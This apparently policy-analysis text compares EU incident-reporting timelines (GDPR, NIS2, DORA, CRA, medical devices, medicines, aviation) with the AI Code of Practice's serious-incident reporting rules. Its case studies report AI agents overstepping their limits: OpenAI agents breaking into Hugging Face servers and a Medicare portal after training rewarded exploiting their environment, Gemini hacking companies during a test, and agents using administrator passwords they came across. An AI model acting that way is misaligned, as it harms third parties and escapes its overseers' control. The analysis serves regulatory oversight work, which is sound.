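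Springlex's *Reporting obligations of manufacturers* (2024) describes a single reporting platform through which the manufacturer notifies ENISA and the CSIRT designated as coordinator at the same time. Citing Commission guidance of July 2026, the law firm Addleshaw Goddard notes that the duty covers products on sale before the law applied and continues after the manufacturer stops supporting them. Manufacturers need not search their old products for problems, since the duty depends on what they know. The Code goes further by committing Signatories to look for incidents. The firm also recommends considering a voluntary report under the CRA when it is unclear how to classify an event, an option that Commitment 9 does not provide.

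### The schemes compared

| Scheme | Trigger | Recipient | First filing | Next filing | Final report |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR | Personal data breach, unless a risk to people is unlikely | Data protection authority | 72 hours from awareness, where feasible | Missing information in phases | None |
| NIS2 | Significant incident | CSIRT or other competent authority | 24 hours from awareness | 72 hours from awareness | One month after the 72-hour notification |
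| DORA | Major IT incident at a financial firm | Financial supervisor | 4 hours from classification, at most 24 hours from awareness | 72 hours after the first filing | One month after the latest intermediate report |
| CRA | Exploited vulnerability or severe incident affecting a product's security | Coordinating CSIRT and ENISA | 24 hours from awareness | 72 hours from awareness | Vulnerability: 14 days after a fix is available. Incident: one month after the 72-hour notification |
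| The Code | Serious incident to which the model's involvement led | AI Office and, as applicable, national authorities | 2, 5, 10 or 15 days from awareness of involvement | At least every four weeks | 60 days after resolution |

The Code follows the same basic sequence as these schemes. A Signatory can file before it knows everything, as under the GDPR. It sends updates even if nothing has changed, as under DORA. It can explain the cause last, as under DORA, NIS2 and the CRA.

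The Code does not require an early warning that simply notifies the AI Office of an incident. An initial report with most of its seven points marked "unknown" could serve as one, but the Code does not oblige a Signatory to file it within a day. When weights are stolen, the AI Office may have to wait five days for information that a CSIRT would get within one day.

One argument for the slower pace is that a company usually learns of a break-in from its own systems, while a Signatory often has to reconstruct an event in somebody else's product. A duty to file within 24 hours on reasonable suspicion would probably produce many false alarms. The industry group DIGITALEUROPE, in *Digital omnibus a first step and what must come next now* (2026), complains that the EU's fragmented timelines already force companies to file premature updates. But the argument for a slower pace is weak for stolen weights,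 because the company can see the copying in its own logs and a day's notice could matter. Requiring a 24-hour warning only for the five-day category would have been a modest addition.

The deadlines for final reports also differ. DORA requires a final report once the root cause analysis is complete, whether or not the firm has put its countermeasures in place. The Code's 60 days start only when the incident is resolved, which requires those measures to be in place. Bank supervisors can therefore hold firms to a date, but the AI Office cannot. A fixed date can fall before anyone understands the incident, and NIS2 allows for this by accepting a progress report.

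### One theft, several filings

In a hypothetical case, a Signatory runs its models as a cloud service and counts as a cloud provider under NIS2, with its main EU office in one member state. At 10:00 on Sunday 11 April 2027, its security staff confirm that an intruder has used an engineer's stolen password to copy the weights of a model already on the market. At 15:00 on Monday, the staff find from the logs that the intruder also copied stored conversations. Some belong to 40,000 consumers, many of whom discussed their health. Others belong to a bank whose staff entered details about its customers while using the model at work. The Signatory tells the bank at 17:00.

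Several duties apply at once, some to the Signatory and some to the bank. The Signatory is the controller for the consumers' conversations but only a processor for the bank's. The bank therefore notifies its own data protection authority, and its 72 hours begin when the Signatory tells it about the breach. The bank must also decide whether the incident is major under DORA. For cloud providers, a 2024 EU regulation lists the exfiltration of trade secrets as a significant incident. This would cover secret model weights, so the Signatory must also notify under NIS2.

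The table assumes that the breach is reportable under the Code, that everyone files on the last permitted day, and that the bank classifies the incident as major within the first 24 hours.

| Due in 2027 | Who files | Filing | Recipient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday 12 April, 10:00 | Signatory | NIS2 early warning | National CSIRT |
| Tuesday 13 April, 17:00 | Bank | DORA initial notification | Financial supervisor |
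| Wednesday 14 April, 10:00 | Signatory | NIS2 notification | National CSIRT |
| Thursday 15 April, 15:00 | Signatory | GDPR notification on the consumers | Data protection authority |
| Thursday 15 April, 17:00 | Bank | GDPR notification on its customers | Data protection authority |
| Friday 16 April | Signatory | Initial report under the Code | AI Office |
| Friday 14 May | Signatory | NIS2 final report | National CSIRT |
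| Friday 14 May | Signatory | First intermediate report under the Code | AI Office |
| 60 days after resolution | Signatory | Final report under the Code | AI Office |

If the bank classified the incident on Tuesday morning, the DORA notification would be due four hours later rather than on Tuesday evening. The Signatory must also inform the 40,000 consumers without undue delay, because a breach of conversations about health probably puts them at high risk.

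The European Data Protection Board's 2023 guidelines require a controller with no establishment in the EU to notify the data protection authority of every member state where affected people live, even if it has a representative in one of them. A Signatory in this position with a popular chatbot could have to send more than two dozen breach notifications, but still only one notification to the AI Office.

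The CRA does not apply here, because the intruder got in with a password and not through a product flaw. If the intruder had also stolen the keys the company uses to sign updates for its desktop app, someone could use them to distribute malicious code under the company's name. The company would then have to send a CRA early warning within 24 hours.

In this sequence the AI Office is notified last, although it is the authority most concerned with stolen weights. It does not routinely receive copies of notifications made under the four laws. By Wednesday morning the Signatory has already written an assessment of the breach for the CSIRT. To meet the Code's requirements, it need only add the model concerned, the evidence of its involvement and any recommendations to authorities. Since the Code also requires reports without undue delay, a cautious company would send both on Wednesday, before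 telling consumers, so that the AI Office does not learn of the theft from the press.

### Keeping the accounts consistent

The authorities may compare filings, and a difference between them can look like concealment even when it has an innocent explanation. The simplest protection is to draft every filing from one internal record that gives a time, a source and a status (confirmed, suspected or unknown) for each fact. Each report should also list the others, with their reference numbers, so that the reader can see which other authorities have been notified.

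Some differences between the filings are legitimate, and the Signatory should explain them in the filings. In the example, the Signatory became aware of the weight theft on Sunday and of the personal data breach on Monday. Both documents should give both dates, because if the GDPR notification gives only Monday and the Code's report only Sunday, somebody may suspect the Signatory of hiding a day's delay. The figures will differ too, since a data protection authority needs the number of people affected, while the AI Office needs to know what a thief could do with the model.

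Corrections cause more trouble than first drafts. If the company discovers on 20 April that the intruder copied two models, the Code would allow it to wait until 14 May to send the correction, the same day the NIS2 final report is due. Sending the correction to both authorities on 20 April avoids leaving one of them with the wrong number. The data protection authority also needs the correction if more conversations were copied with the second model.

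The Signatory must give the likely root cause in its NIS2 final report by 14 May. The Code's root cause analysis could come months later, but earlier findings belong in the intermediate reports. If the Signatory tells the CSIRT on 14 May that the engineer's account lacked two-factor authentication, it should include that finding in the update due to the AI Office the same day.

NIS2 concerns the company's networks, so the company may reasonably consider the incident handled once it has removed the intruder and secured its systems. Under the Code, the AI Office's file on stolen weights may stay open for years, even after the CSIRT has closed its case. If so, the company should state in its final NIS2 report that the AI Office's file is still open, or a reader might conclude that the danger has passed.

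### The proposed single reporting point

In November 2025, the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to the EU's digital laws, partly to reduce this duplication. Companies would report an incident once, to a single EU-level entry point, which would pass the report to the authorities concerned. The European Parliament's *Simplification of the digital legislative framework* summarises the principle as "report once, share many". The AI Act is not on the law firm Taylor Wessing's list of schemes the entry point would cover, which consists of the GDPR, NIS2, DORA, the CRA, and the EU's rules on critical entities and on electronic identification. In February 2026, DIGITALEUROPE asked legislators to add the AI Act and require one template for all the schemes.

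The Commission also proposed to relax the GDPR's rules on breach notification. According to Bird & Bird's *Digital Omnibus package*, a controller would notify the authority only of breaches likely to cause a high risk, and would have 96 hours instead of 72. The European Data Protection Board would draw up a common template. According to *Unpacking the EU Digital Simplification Omnibus*, a set of conference slides, EU data protection authorities supported the higher threshold and longer deadline in a joint opinion of 10 February 2026.

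Member states were less keen on a central entry point. In June, Pisonero reported that more than a dozen of them, including Germany, France and Spain, backed a compromise that would let each country set up its own entry point, provided the national systems could exchange data. ENISA would run only an information point. The Council adopted its negotiating position on 21 October 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). The position provides for a national entry point in each member state and an information point at EU level (The Brussels Times, *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns*, 2026). According to White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*, it also includes steps towards a harmonised notification framework and rules for cross-border incidents. It keeps the 96-hour deadline (Diario Sabemos, *Bruselas quiere simplificar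 el RGPD*, 2026).

The Parliament has not yet agreed its own position. Its civil liberties and industry committees published a joint draft report on 25 June, according to MLex's *Data intermediation, Data Act expanded in EU lawmakers' Digital Omnibus draft report* (2026). By early December, the talks had paused because of disagreements within the European People's Party, the largest group, the Swedish business federation Svenskt Näringsliv reports in *Digital Omnibus*. The Parliament needs a position before it can begin negotiations with the Council, so the 72-hour deadline and the separate portals remain in force.

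The proposals would help a Signatory only a little if they pass. Under a 96-hour deadline, the GDPR notification in the example would be due at 15:00 on Friday 16 April, the same day as the initial report to the AI Office. The health conversations would probably still meet the higher threshold. The Signatory could send its NIS2 and GDPR notifications through one portal, but its report under the Code would still go through EU SEND.

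## Staged reporting in aviation, medicines and medical devices

Older EU rules for medical devices, medicines and aircraft, like the Code, let a company report an incident before it knows the cause. They differ in who then looks for the cause, what evidence is available and how long the search may take. The device rules are the most relevant, because three of the Code's four deadlines come from them.

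### Medical devices and the origin of the 2, 10 and 15 days

Under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2017/745* (2017), manufacturers must report serious incidents with medical devices to national authorities within two days for a serious public health threat, 10 days for a death or an unanticipated serious deterioration in someone's health, and 15 days for any other serious incident. They must report sooner if they establish earlier that the device may reasonably have been the cause.

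Suppose an insulin pump delivers far too much insulin and the patient falls into a coma. If the hospital tells the manufacturer on 1 March, the manufacturer must report the incident by 11 March. It can file an incomplete report and complete it later. It must investigate without delay, and it may not alter the pump in a way that could affect later findings on the cause until it has told the authority. It then sends a final report with its conclusions and any corrective action, but the Regulation sets no deadline for that report.

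The rule for high-risk AI systems, in the European Commission's *Article 73*, sets the same three reporting periods as the device law and also lets companies file an incomplete first report. In almost identical words, it bans companies from altering the product before telling the authorities. The legislators evidently worked from the device law, and the Code's drafters then kept the three periods.

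| | Medical devices (2017) | AI Act, Article 73 (2024) | The Code (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 days | Serious public health threat | Widespread infringement, or serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure |
| 5 days | No such period | No such period | Serious cybersecurity breach |
| 10 days | Death, or unanticipated serious deterioration in health | Death | Death |
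| 15 days | Other serious incidents | Other serious incidents | Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or breach of fundamental-rights law |
| Counted from | Awareness of the incident or threat | Awareness of the incident | Awareness of the model's involvement |
| Final report | Required, with no date | "Complete report", with no date | 60 days after resolution |

The Code keeps the device law's reporting periods but applies them to different events. The device law's two-day period covers threats, so a manufacturer that finds contamination in a batch of heart valves may have to report it before any patient falls ill. Under the Code, the two-day period applies only to disruption that has already happened.

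The final AI Act also dropped near misses, covering only incidents that lead to harm. The device Regulation defines a serious incident as one that led, "might have led or might lead" to death or another serious outcome, and the Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act used the same words. A manufacturer must therefore report a faulty pump that a nurse switches off just before it delivers a fatal dose, but a Signatory need not report an agent that an engineer stops just before it deletes a hospital's records.

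The Code allows 15 days to report a serious injury, up from 10 under the medical device rules. If a woman with diabetes spent a week in hospital because her insulin pump failed, the manufacturer would have 10 days to report it, but the Signatory would have 15 if the cause was a chatbot telling her to stop taking insulin.

A medical device manufacturer that is unsure whether an incident is reportable must still report it within the normal period. The AI rules have no such provision. Adding one to the Code would settle many of the doubtful cases, such as outages that may be permanent.

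The EU may soon remove the 15-day period from the 2017 Regulation, the law it came from. Before that Regulation, manufacturers had 30 days to report serious incidents that caused neither death nor serious deterioration in health, according to Oriel STAT, a consultancy. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) would restore the 30 days and leave the two- and 10-day periods unchanged. The European Parliament was due to vote on the revision in December 2026, according to Redacción Médica's *La Eurocámara votará en diciembre la simplificación de los reglamentos* (2026). If the revision becomes law, device manufacturers will have twice as long as AI companies to report the least urgent serious incidents.

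That would not show that 15 days is too short for AI. The Commission wants to reduce the burden on manufacturers, many of them small, after an evaluation found that the costs of the device rules were high and often disproportionate. The evaluation covered everything from clinical evidence to certification, and also found that the rules had made devices safer. Providers of systemic-risk models are mostly large companies, and the Code already allows simpler terms for small ones.

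### Why device manufacturers can meet the deadlines

A device manufacturer has usually prepared much of what an incident report needs before an incident happens. Its product has a stated medical purpose, and its technical documentation describes and quantifies the expected side effects. An identification number shows which product was involved. The EU report form uses internationally agreed codes for what went wrong with the device, what happened to the patient and what the investigation found. The device often survives the incident, so an engineer can take it apart.

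A general-purpose model has no single purpose, so its provider cannot list its possible failures nearly as completely. Risk assessments under the Code concentrate on a few large dangers, such as major cyberattacks, so the Signatory in the hospital example probably would not have learned from them how often its agent uses passwords it happens to find. Commitment 9 also does not prescribe any codes. One company might describe the outage as unauthorised access and another as a tool error, and the AI Office would struggle to count the two together.

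An AI provider has one advantage over the manufacturer of a broken pump because it can run an exact copy of the model thousands of times, provided it has kept the version involved.

Device authorities also have procedures for checking a manufacturer's account. They collect reports from doctors and patients and pass suspected serious incidents on to the manufacturer. If the manufacturer thinks an incident was not serious, it must explain why, and the authority can still require a report. Authorities monitor the manufacturer's investigation and can start an independent one. The AI Office has broad powers, but neither Article 55 nor the Code provides for this exchange of reports and explanations. Such an exchange might have helped in the RubyGems case, which OpenAI did not formally report.

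Authorities may let a manufacturer send periodic summaries of similar serious incidents if it has found the root cause or implemented a corrective action, or if such incidents are common and well documented. The Code lets a Signatory group similar incidents without the AI Office's agreement and without knowing whether they share a cause.

The other rule, on trends, requires a manufacturer to report a statistically significant increase in minor incidents or expected side effects if the increase could change the balance between the device's benefits and risks. The manufacturer sets the expected frequency and the statistical method in advance. Suppose complaints about wrong doses from a chatbot rose from two to nine per million health conversations. A similar rule could require the provider to report the increase before anyone was seriously harmed, whereas the Code requires no report until a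 serious incident has occurred.

### When the AI product is itself a medical device

The two schemes can overlap. If the health app that recommended a fatal dose counts as a medical device, its maker must report the death under the device law within 10 days of learning of it. If the app is also a high-risk AI system, Article 73 requires the maker to report only breaches of fundamental-rights law.

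The national authorities' duty to pass AI incidents to the Commission may therefore not cover the death. Under the device law, reports go into an electronic system that the Commission can access, but the staff who use it are unlikely to supervise AI models. The Signatory's own report may be the only one addressed to the AI Office, and the deadline for it starts to run only when the Signatory learns that its model was involved. A Signatory that supplies makers of medical software could learn of incidents sooner through its contracts, for instance by requiring those makers to send it a copy of any device report within a day.

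### Medicines: finding a cause in many unproven reports

EU medicines law sets different deadlines for drugs on sale and drugs in trials. After approval, a company has 15 days to report a serious suspected side effect, including a fatal one, and 90 days to report a non-serious one that occurs in the EU. In a clinical trial, the sponsor has seven days to report a suspected reaction that is fatal or life-threatening and unexpected based on the drug's documentation, and 15 days to report other unexpected serious reactions. As with devices, the sponsor may send an incomplete report and follow it up.

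The trial rules also give the sponsor seven days to report a reaction after learning that it was fatal, even if it seemed less serious at first. The Code leaves this question open. A similar sentence from the AI Office would correct the deadline that the Code's literal wording sets when a user dies some time after the incident.

On 25 November 2026, the European Parliament approved a reform of medicines law to prevent shortages, improve access to treatment and encourage innovation (Euronews, *European Parliament approves new EU medicines rules*, 2026). The existing reporting periods remain in force for now.

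Companies can meet these periods because a valid report only has to identify a patient, a reporter, a suspected medicine and a suspected reaction. It does not have to show that the medicine caused the reaction, which is often never established. If a 75-year-old man who takes five drugs has a heart attack, his doctor may suspect one of them but has no way to check whether he would have had the heart attack without it.

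Regulators look for causes by pooling the reports. The European Medicines Agency keeps a database, EudraVigilance, in which a standard medical dictionary gives each reaction the same name whichever company or country reports it. Analysts compare how often a reaction appears in reports on one drug with how often it appears in reports on all the others. One common measure is the proportional reporting ratio:

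ratio = [a ÷ (a + b)] ÷ [c ÷ (c + d)]

Here *a* is the number of reports that name both the drug and the reaction, and *b* is the number that name the drug with other reactions. For all other drugs, *c* and *d* are the corresponding numbers.

Suppose a database holds 1,000 reports on a new painkiller, 30 of which mention liver failure, and 200,000 reports on other drugs, 1,000 of which mention it. The shares are 3% and 0.5%, so the ratio is 6. A common rule of thumb is that a ratio of at least 2 is worth investigating if there are three or more cases and a statistical test indicates that chance is an unlikely explanation.

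Experts use a high ratio only to decide where to look. Doctors may have prescribed the painkiller mainly to patients whose livers were already damaged, or a newspaper story may have prompted a wave of reports. So experts read the individual cases and, if necessary, ask for a proper study.

Pooling reports can work even though most side effects go unreported. Hazell and Shakir's 2006 review of 37 studies found that a median of 94% of adverse drug reactions went unreported. If liver failure goes unreported about as often with one drug as with another, the missing reports reduce all four numbers but leave the ratio roughly the same. The database can't show how common a side effect is, because it doesn't record how many people took the drug without harm.

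### Could the AI Office pool reports in the same way?

The AI Office will probably receive too few reports for this method, because only a few Signatories have systemic-risk models and they report only serious events. A drug also stays chemically the same for decades, but a provider may replace a model within months, which would spread the few reports over many versions.

A provider that keeps logs is better placed than the AI Office to calculate a failure rate, because it can count both the failures and the occasions on which nothing went wrong. Drug companies cannot calculate such a rate from side-effect reports. In the hospital example, the Signatory found 46 sessions in which agents tried to use an administrator's password. If it also counted all the sessions in which an agent came across one, it could say whether agents tried to use the password once in 50 cases or once in 5,000, and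 whether a new model version made this more common.

The Signatory should include figures like these under point 9, on related patterns. The AI Office could compare them between companies only if the companies counted the same things in the same way, as the medical dictionary allows for drugs. An agreed list of a few dozen kinds of failure would be a start. The count would still omit logs that a customer has asked the provider not to store.

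Reports from outside the company can also help. Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, studied reporting in nine US industries and concluded that wider coverage may be important for AI, because many people hold information about the same harm. They point to MedWatch, the US system for medicines, which has different forms for different kinds of reporter. The Code does not call for such an elaborate system.

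### Aviation: three days, 30 days and three months

Aviation has one scheme for everyday safety problems, which the law calls occurrences, and another for accidents. Under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) No 376/2014* (2014), staff such as pilots, engineers and air traffic controllers have 72 hours to report an occurrence to their organisation, which then has 72 hours to tell the authority. If the organisation's analysis identifies an actual or potential safety risk, it sends the authority any preliminary results and planned action within 30 days of the original notification. Final results, where required, are due in principle within three months.

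For example, if a mechanic finds a cracked bracket on 1 March and reports it on 3 March, the airline must tell the authority by 6 March. The preliminary analysis is due on 2 April and the final one on 3 June.

Giving employees their own time limit avoids some of the uncertainty about whose knowledge counts. Under aviation's rules, the analyst who mentioned the damage at a water utility only in a team chat would have had three days to report it, and the company would then have had three more. A Signatory could adopt an internal limit, but the limit would have to be a matter of hours because some incidents must be reported within two days.

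Aviation's final report, unlike the Code's, is due by a set date even if the problem is unresolved, though the organisation can get an extension if it justifies one. The 30-day report also has to be useful on its own. Under guidance from EASA, the EU's aviation safety agency, the holder of an aircraft design approval should include its latest position on whether the unsafe condition is confirmed, first results with any known causes, containment measures already in place, and a risk assessment supporting the view that the product can safely stay in use until the fix is ready.

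The Code's first intermediate report is due at almost the same point, after four weeks, but Measure 9.3 does not require the Signatory to explain in it why the model can remain available in the meantime. A Signatory should add that explanation, because it must decide anyway whether to leave the model running, and the AI Office will want to know the reasons.

### How well the aviation scheme works

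The best evidence on any of these schemes is in the European Commission's *Annexes to COM(2020)733* (2020), a review of the aviation Regulation. The Commission found no evidence that organisations generally miss the 30-day deadline, though many in the industry called it too short. This suggests companies can produce a preliminary analysis in a month if nobody expects it to be complete.

Some member states told the Commission that collecting and processing reports left their regulators little time for analysis and follow-up. The AI Office could have the same problem if it encouraged Signatories to report every doubtful case, although the number of Signatories limits the volume of reports.

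After the Regulation took effect in 2015, the accident rate fell from 3.5 to 1.3 per million flights. The Commission's model of what would have happened without it showed no such fall. The Commission concluded only that the Regulation had "likely" made some contribution, because many safety measures operate together and it could not separate their effects. With only a handful of AI incident reports a year, it would be even harder to show that Commitment 9 had prevented anything.

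Aviation authorities also send occurrence reports to a common database, the European Central Repository, within 30 days of receiving them, according to EASA's *4.1 What is the reporting flow implied by the Regulation?*. Each member state publishes an anonymised safety review at least once a year. The Code does not commit the AI Office to publish anything comparable, so a provider may not learn that another company's agents have failed in the same way as its own.

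Reporting can be nearly complete for some kinds of event. Wei and Heim cite an estimate that US reporting systems capture 91% of collisions between commercial aircraft and wildlife. One system supplied most of the reports, and at least 10 others contributed. These collisions usually leave a mark on the aircraft, and both pilots and ground staff can notice them. Drug side effects are much easier to miss, because the patient's illness may have another cause.

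AI incidents include both kinds. An agent that breaks into a server leaves traces in two companies' logs, so a determined search should find most such cases. Harmful advice is harder to detect, more like a drug's side effect. If a man follows a chatbot's suggestion and dies, his family may never open the conversation, and the company may have deleted it.

### Protecting the people who report

Much of what aviation authorities know comes from people reporting their own mistakes, which they would have little reason to do if they regularly lost their jobs for it. EU law therefore requires a "just culture", in which organisations may not punish front-line staff for actions or decisions in keeping with their experience and training. This protection does not cover gross negligence, wilful violations or destructive acts.

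Each member state must designate a body to implement these principles, but the Commission found that 11 had not and opened infringement cases against them. Anonymity is also difficult to preserve in small organisations, where colleagues can often work out from the circumstances who filed a report.

An engineer at an AI company who switches off a filter for a test and forgets to turn it back on is in much the same position as a pilot who misreads an instrument. The Code's recital that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing applies to the company and does not protect the engineer. Measure 8.3 lists examples of a healthy risk culture, which include not retaliating against people who give authorities information about systemic risks, and internal reporting channels that staff actively use. Neither guarantees that employees who report their own honest mistakes will keep their jobs. A Signatory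 could guarantee this in its own rules, and would probably learn of incidents sooner if it did.

Wei and Heim see a conflict between learning from incidents and holding companies to account, because people keep quiet about incidents if reporting them may lead to a fine. They found few systems that do both and suggest separate systems for the two purposes. The AI Office combines the two purposes, which gives a Signatory's lawyers a reason to check every sentence of a report.

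### Accident investigation and flight recorders

The International Civil Aviation Organization, a UN agency, maintains Annex 13 to the Chicago Convention, which contains the international rules for investigating aviation accidents. The investigators are independent of the airline, the manufacturer and the regulator. They send out a preliminary report within 30 days and aim to publish the final one within 12 months. If they can't, they publish an interim statement on each anniversary of the accident. Their sole purpose is to prevent further accidents, and they do not apportion blame.

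Investigators also have recordings to work from, because large aircraft must carry recorders that survive a crash and store flight data and cockpit sound. They still need wreckage, maintenance records and witnesses, but the recorders usually provide a timeline within days of being recovered.

The same rules worked out very differently after two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX. In both, flight-control software reacted to a faulty sensor by repeatedly pushing the nose down. Lion Air flight 610 crashed on 29 October 2018, killing 189 people. Divers recovered the flight data recorder three days later, and Boeing sent airlines a warning on 6 November. Indonesian investigators published a preliminary report after 30 days and the final report just within a year of the crash.

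Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed on 10 March 2019, killing 157 people. The preliminary report appeared less than a month later, but the final report did not appear until December 2022, more than three and a half years after the crash. Regulators around the world grounded the aircraft type within days, before either report was published.

The early facts about the Lion Air crash were enough to issue a warning, but aircraft of the same type kept flying, and a second one crashed within five months. The usefulness of an early report therefore depends on how its readers respond. After an initial report on a dangerous agent, the AI Office would likewise have to choose between accepting the provider's assurances and restricting the model while the cause is still uncertain.

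AI has no equivalent of aviation's flight recorders or permanent investigators. Providers delete logs on their own schedules. Outside investigators have so far worked only on terms agreed with the companies, whereas an airline has no say in whether an accident is investigated. Wei and Heim call incident investigation in AI "immature".

Aviation also has a standard way of describing human causes, the Human Factors Analysis and Classification System, which Ezell and colleagues cite as a model. It sorts these causes into organisational influences, unsafe supervision, preconditions for unsafe acts, and unsafe acts. Investigators who use it may still disagree on the cause, but they consider the same categories. Anyone using it to investigate the hospital outage would have to ask who at the contractor approved the agent's access, and who at the Signatory decided that the model was ready for such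 work. A company could complete its root cause analysis under point 8 without asking either question.

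## Whether the windows allow time for root cause analysis

In the hospital example, the initial report was due on 3 March and the root cause analysis on 29 June, 118 days later. On paper, then, the short windows don't reduce the time available to find a cause. In practice, this depends on how much a company must already know when it first files and whether anything makes it finish the analysis afterwards.

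### The case for warning first

The *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* lists an early warning system as the first aim of incident reporting and accountability as the second. The European Commission's *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template* adds quick action to these aims. A warning can be useful long before anyone has found the cause. On 3 March the Signatory could tell the AI Office which contractor's agent had corrupted the records, and other hospitals could suspend that agent without knowing why it had used the password.

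Companies that wait for a full explanation before reporting an incident can report it too late. Fischer and Presta describe how an OpenAI agent breached the statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI took a month to tell the government, and did so by email to a general public inbox. It later apologised and admitted that it should have shared preliminary findings before it finished investigating.

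The Hugging Face breach shows why a company should not have to name the cause at once. In July, the known facts were that OpenAI's models had reached the internet through a previously unknown flaw in third-party software. A company required to name a cause that week would probably have named the flaw and proposed a patch. OpenAI's technical report, published 37 days after the company linked its models to the breach, added a deeper cause that a patch would not have fixed. The report found that training had sometimes rewarded agents for exploiting their own environment, according to *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026).

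Reporting and analysis still need some of the same people, because the engineers who can read an agent's logs are often the ones who have to stop it. Arnold and Llerena suggest that where rapid reporting would interfere with mitigation, a law could require a simple notice first and a thorough report later. The Code's initial report is longer, but it adds little work for a company that may answer "unknown" to most of it.

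### How much the company must already know

Point 5 of Measure 9.2 requires a company to describe evidence of its model's involvement within days, but it doesn't require the company to explain why the model acted as it did. This is consistent with the argument above, because establishing that a model did something is much quicker than explaining why. OpenAI established the link between its agents and Hugging Face from credentials in a set of files, and the explanation took weeks more. The company must already have some evidence of involvement when the reporting window opens, because the window opens only when the company becomes aware of that involvement. It can use that evidence for the entry.

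The windows are therefore easier to meet than they look, partly because they exclude the time a company spends finding the link. If OpenAI had found those credentials only in September, a report five days later would still have been on time. Harmonious Discourse's *The Courtesy Regime* argues more broadly that everything known about AI containment failures was disclosed voluntarily.

Root cause analysis is harder when an incident involves several models. Tech Policy Press' *EU Regulations Are Not Ready for Multiagent AI Incidents* criticises the draft guidance for assuming a single agent, a single event and simple causation, when some of the most serious risks come from interactions between systems. For example, a hospital's ordering agent, built on one company's model, and a supplier's sales agent, built on another's, might keep reacting to each other until the hospital runs out of a drug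 and a patient dies. Each company's logs may show a model doing roughly what its customer asked.

Both companies should report, because the Code covers indirect involvement. But the root cause analysis requires logs from both companies, and Commitment 9 does not require them to share those logs, so extra time would not solve the problem. The AI Office may be the only body that receives both reports, so it would have to notice that they describe the same event.

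### Too hasty, too short, too slow

Fast reporting may make a Signatory's first account hard to revise. If the Signatory tells the AI Office that the contractor's script caused the hospital outage, the Signatory's staff may keep looking for evidence that it did, and its lawyers may fear that changing the account will look like concealment.

A company can avoid most of this by leaving causes out of the initial report and correcting mistakes in its updates. If it said nothing, journalists and victims would still give their own accounts, which could also be wrong. The objection is a good reason to discourage early speculation but does little to justify later deadlines.

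Two days is also enough time to warn the AI Office when a downstream provider holds the logs, provided the Office does not treat the report as a finding about the model. If the contractor had telephoned on 1 March but refused to release its logs until its lawyers approved, the Signatory would still have had its own record of the agent's requests, unless the customer had opted out of storage or was running a downloaded copy of the model. Even with no logs, the Signatory could have named the contractor and the hospitals and listed what it did not know, which would have been a useful warning, though poor evidence.

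The complaint that the windows are too long is more convincing for an attack still under way. According to Constantin, OpenAI's agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories, much of it within 13 hours. The Code allows 120 hours to report a cyberattack. No reporting deadline would have protected Hugging Face, because OpenAI did not yet know that its agents were responsible. But a fast report can protect the next victim, especially when an attacker is still active or has a copy of the model's weights.

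The AI Office is not an emergency service, and national cybersecurity teams receive warnings within 24 hours under NIS2. But those warnings often come from the victim, who may not know which company can switch the agent off. The requirement to report "without undue delay" should make the Signatory report sooner in such a case, but a company under pressure will find a numerical deadline easier to follow.

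### No deadline for the cause

The final report is due 60 days after the Signatory considers the incident resolved, so a Signatory can delay its explanation by delaying its analysis. The four-weekly updates and the Commission's power to demand information help mainly if the Signatory is already investigating.

Providers of high-risk AI systems must begin a thorough investigation immediately after reporting a serious incident (Taylor Wessing, 2025). The Code commits Signatories to investigate but does not specify when they must begin, which is the weakest part of its design. In the hospital example, the Signatory could have left the logs unread until June, sent updates saying that work continued, and still met every deadline in Measure 9.3.

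### Incidents that outsiders find

The windows depend on the provider noticing an incident, yet outsiders discovered several of the known cases. Hugging Face itself detected the intruder in its systems, and independent researchers found the messages on the German wiki. Noticing an incident also doesn't always lead to prompt disclosure. Fischer and Presta write that Google's Gemini hacked three companies during a test that an outside laboratory ran. Google told the public almost two months later, after *The Wall Street Journal* asked for a comment.

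The AI Office has channels for whistleblowers and for firms that build on general-purpose models, and the European Commission launched a complaint tool with them, but these only partly solve the problem. All three are for alleged violations of the Act, and the complaint tool covers providers of AI *systems* that the AI Office supervises. A company in Hugging Face's position on 16 July would have known that an agent had broken in, but not whom to accuse. A simple form where victims could describe what happened and what traces the agent left would suit such a company better.

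Evidence from aviation suggests that extra reporters add a modest number of new cases and more information about others. In the study of wildlife collisions that Wei and Heim cite, reports from air traffic staff made up 7% of the US database and added information to another 7%. Outside reporters may matter more for AI, because harmful advice is harder to notice than a bird strike.

### Who reads the reports

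The AI Office is small for its task. Pisonero Hernández's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office* reports that Henna Virkkunen told a member of the European Parliament that the office had more than 140 staff, over 40 of them in its AI safety unit. The Next Web's *Europe gets its AI enforcement powers on Sunday* put the unit that evaluates the most advanced models at 36 people in July 2026. Five members of Parliament had warned the Commission in May that the office's resources did not appear to match its tasks. In a statement published with the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the chairs who led the drafting called for 100 staff in the safety unit alone.

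A team of 40 can read the reports, because the chairs who drafted the chapter assumed that only five to 15 providers would have systemic-risk models, and serious incidents should be rare. Checking a root cause analysis takes far more work than reading it. The outside investigation of the Hugging Face breach used about $400,000 of computing, even though it did not cover training or safeguards.

The office gets outside help from its Scientific Panel of 60 independent experts. The European Commission's *AI scientific panel* records a special meeting on 9 October about incidents in which companies lost control of models. Most members work in academia, so they can advise on an investigation more easily than run one. The office's workload could also grow quickly. The chairs cited estimates that hundreds of models would pass the Act's computing threshold within a few years, and urged the Commission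 to narrow the class.

If the office cannot check the final reports, the time the Code allows for root cause analysis mostly benefits the company that writes them. That is an argument for giving the office more staff, because longer windows would only delay the reports it has to check.

### The American state laws

No US federal law clearly requires companies to report AI agents that break out of their tests, according to Fischer and Presta, so the main American rules are state laws. California's SB 53 gives developers of the most advanced models 15 days to report a "critical safety incident", or 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 take effect at the start of 2027 and allow 72 hours.

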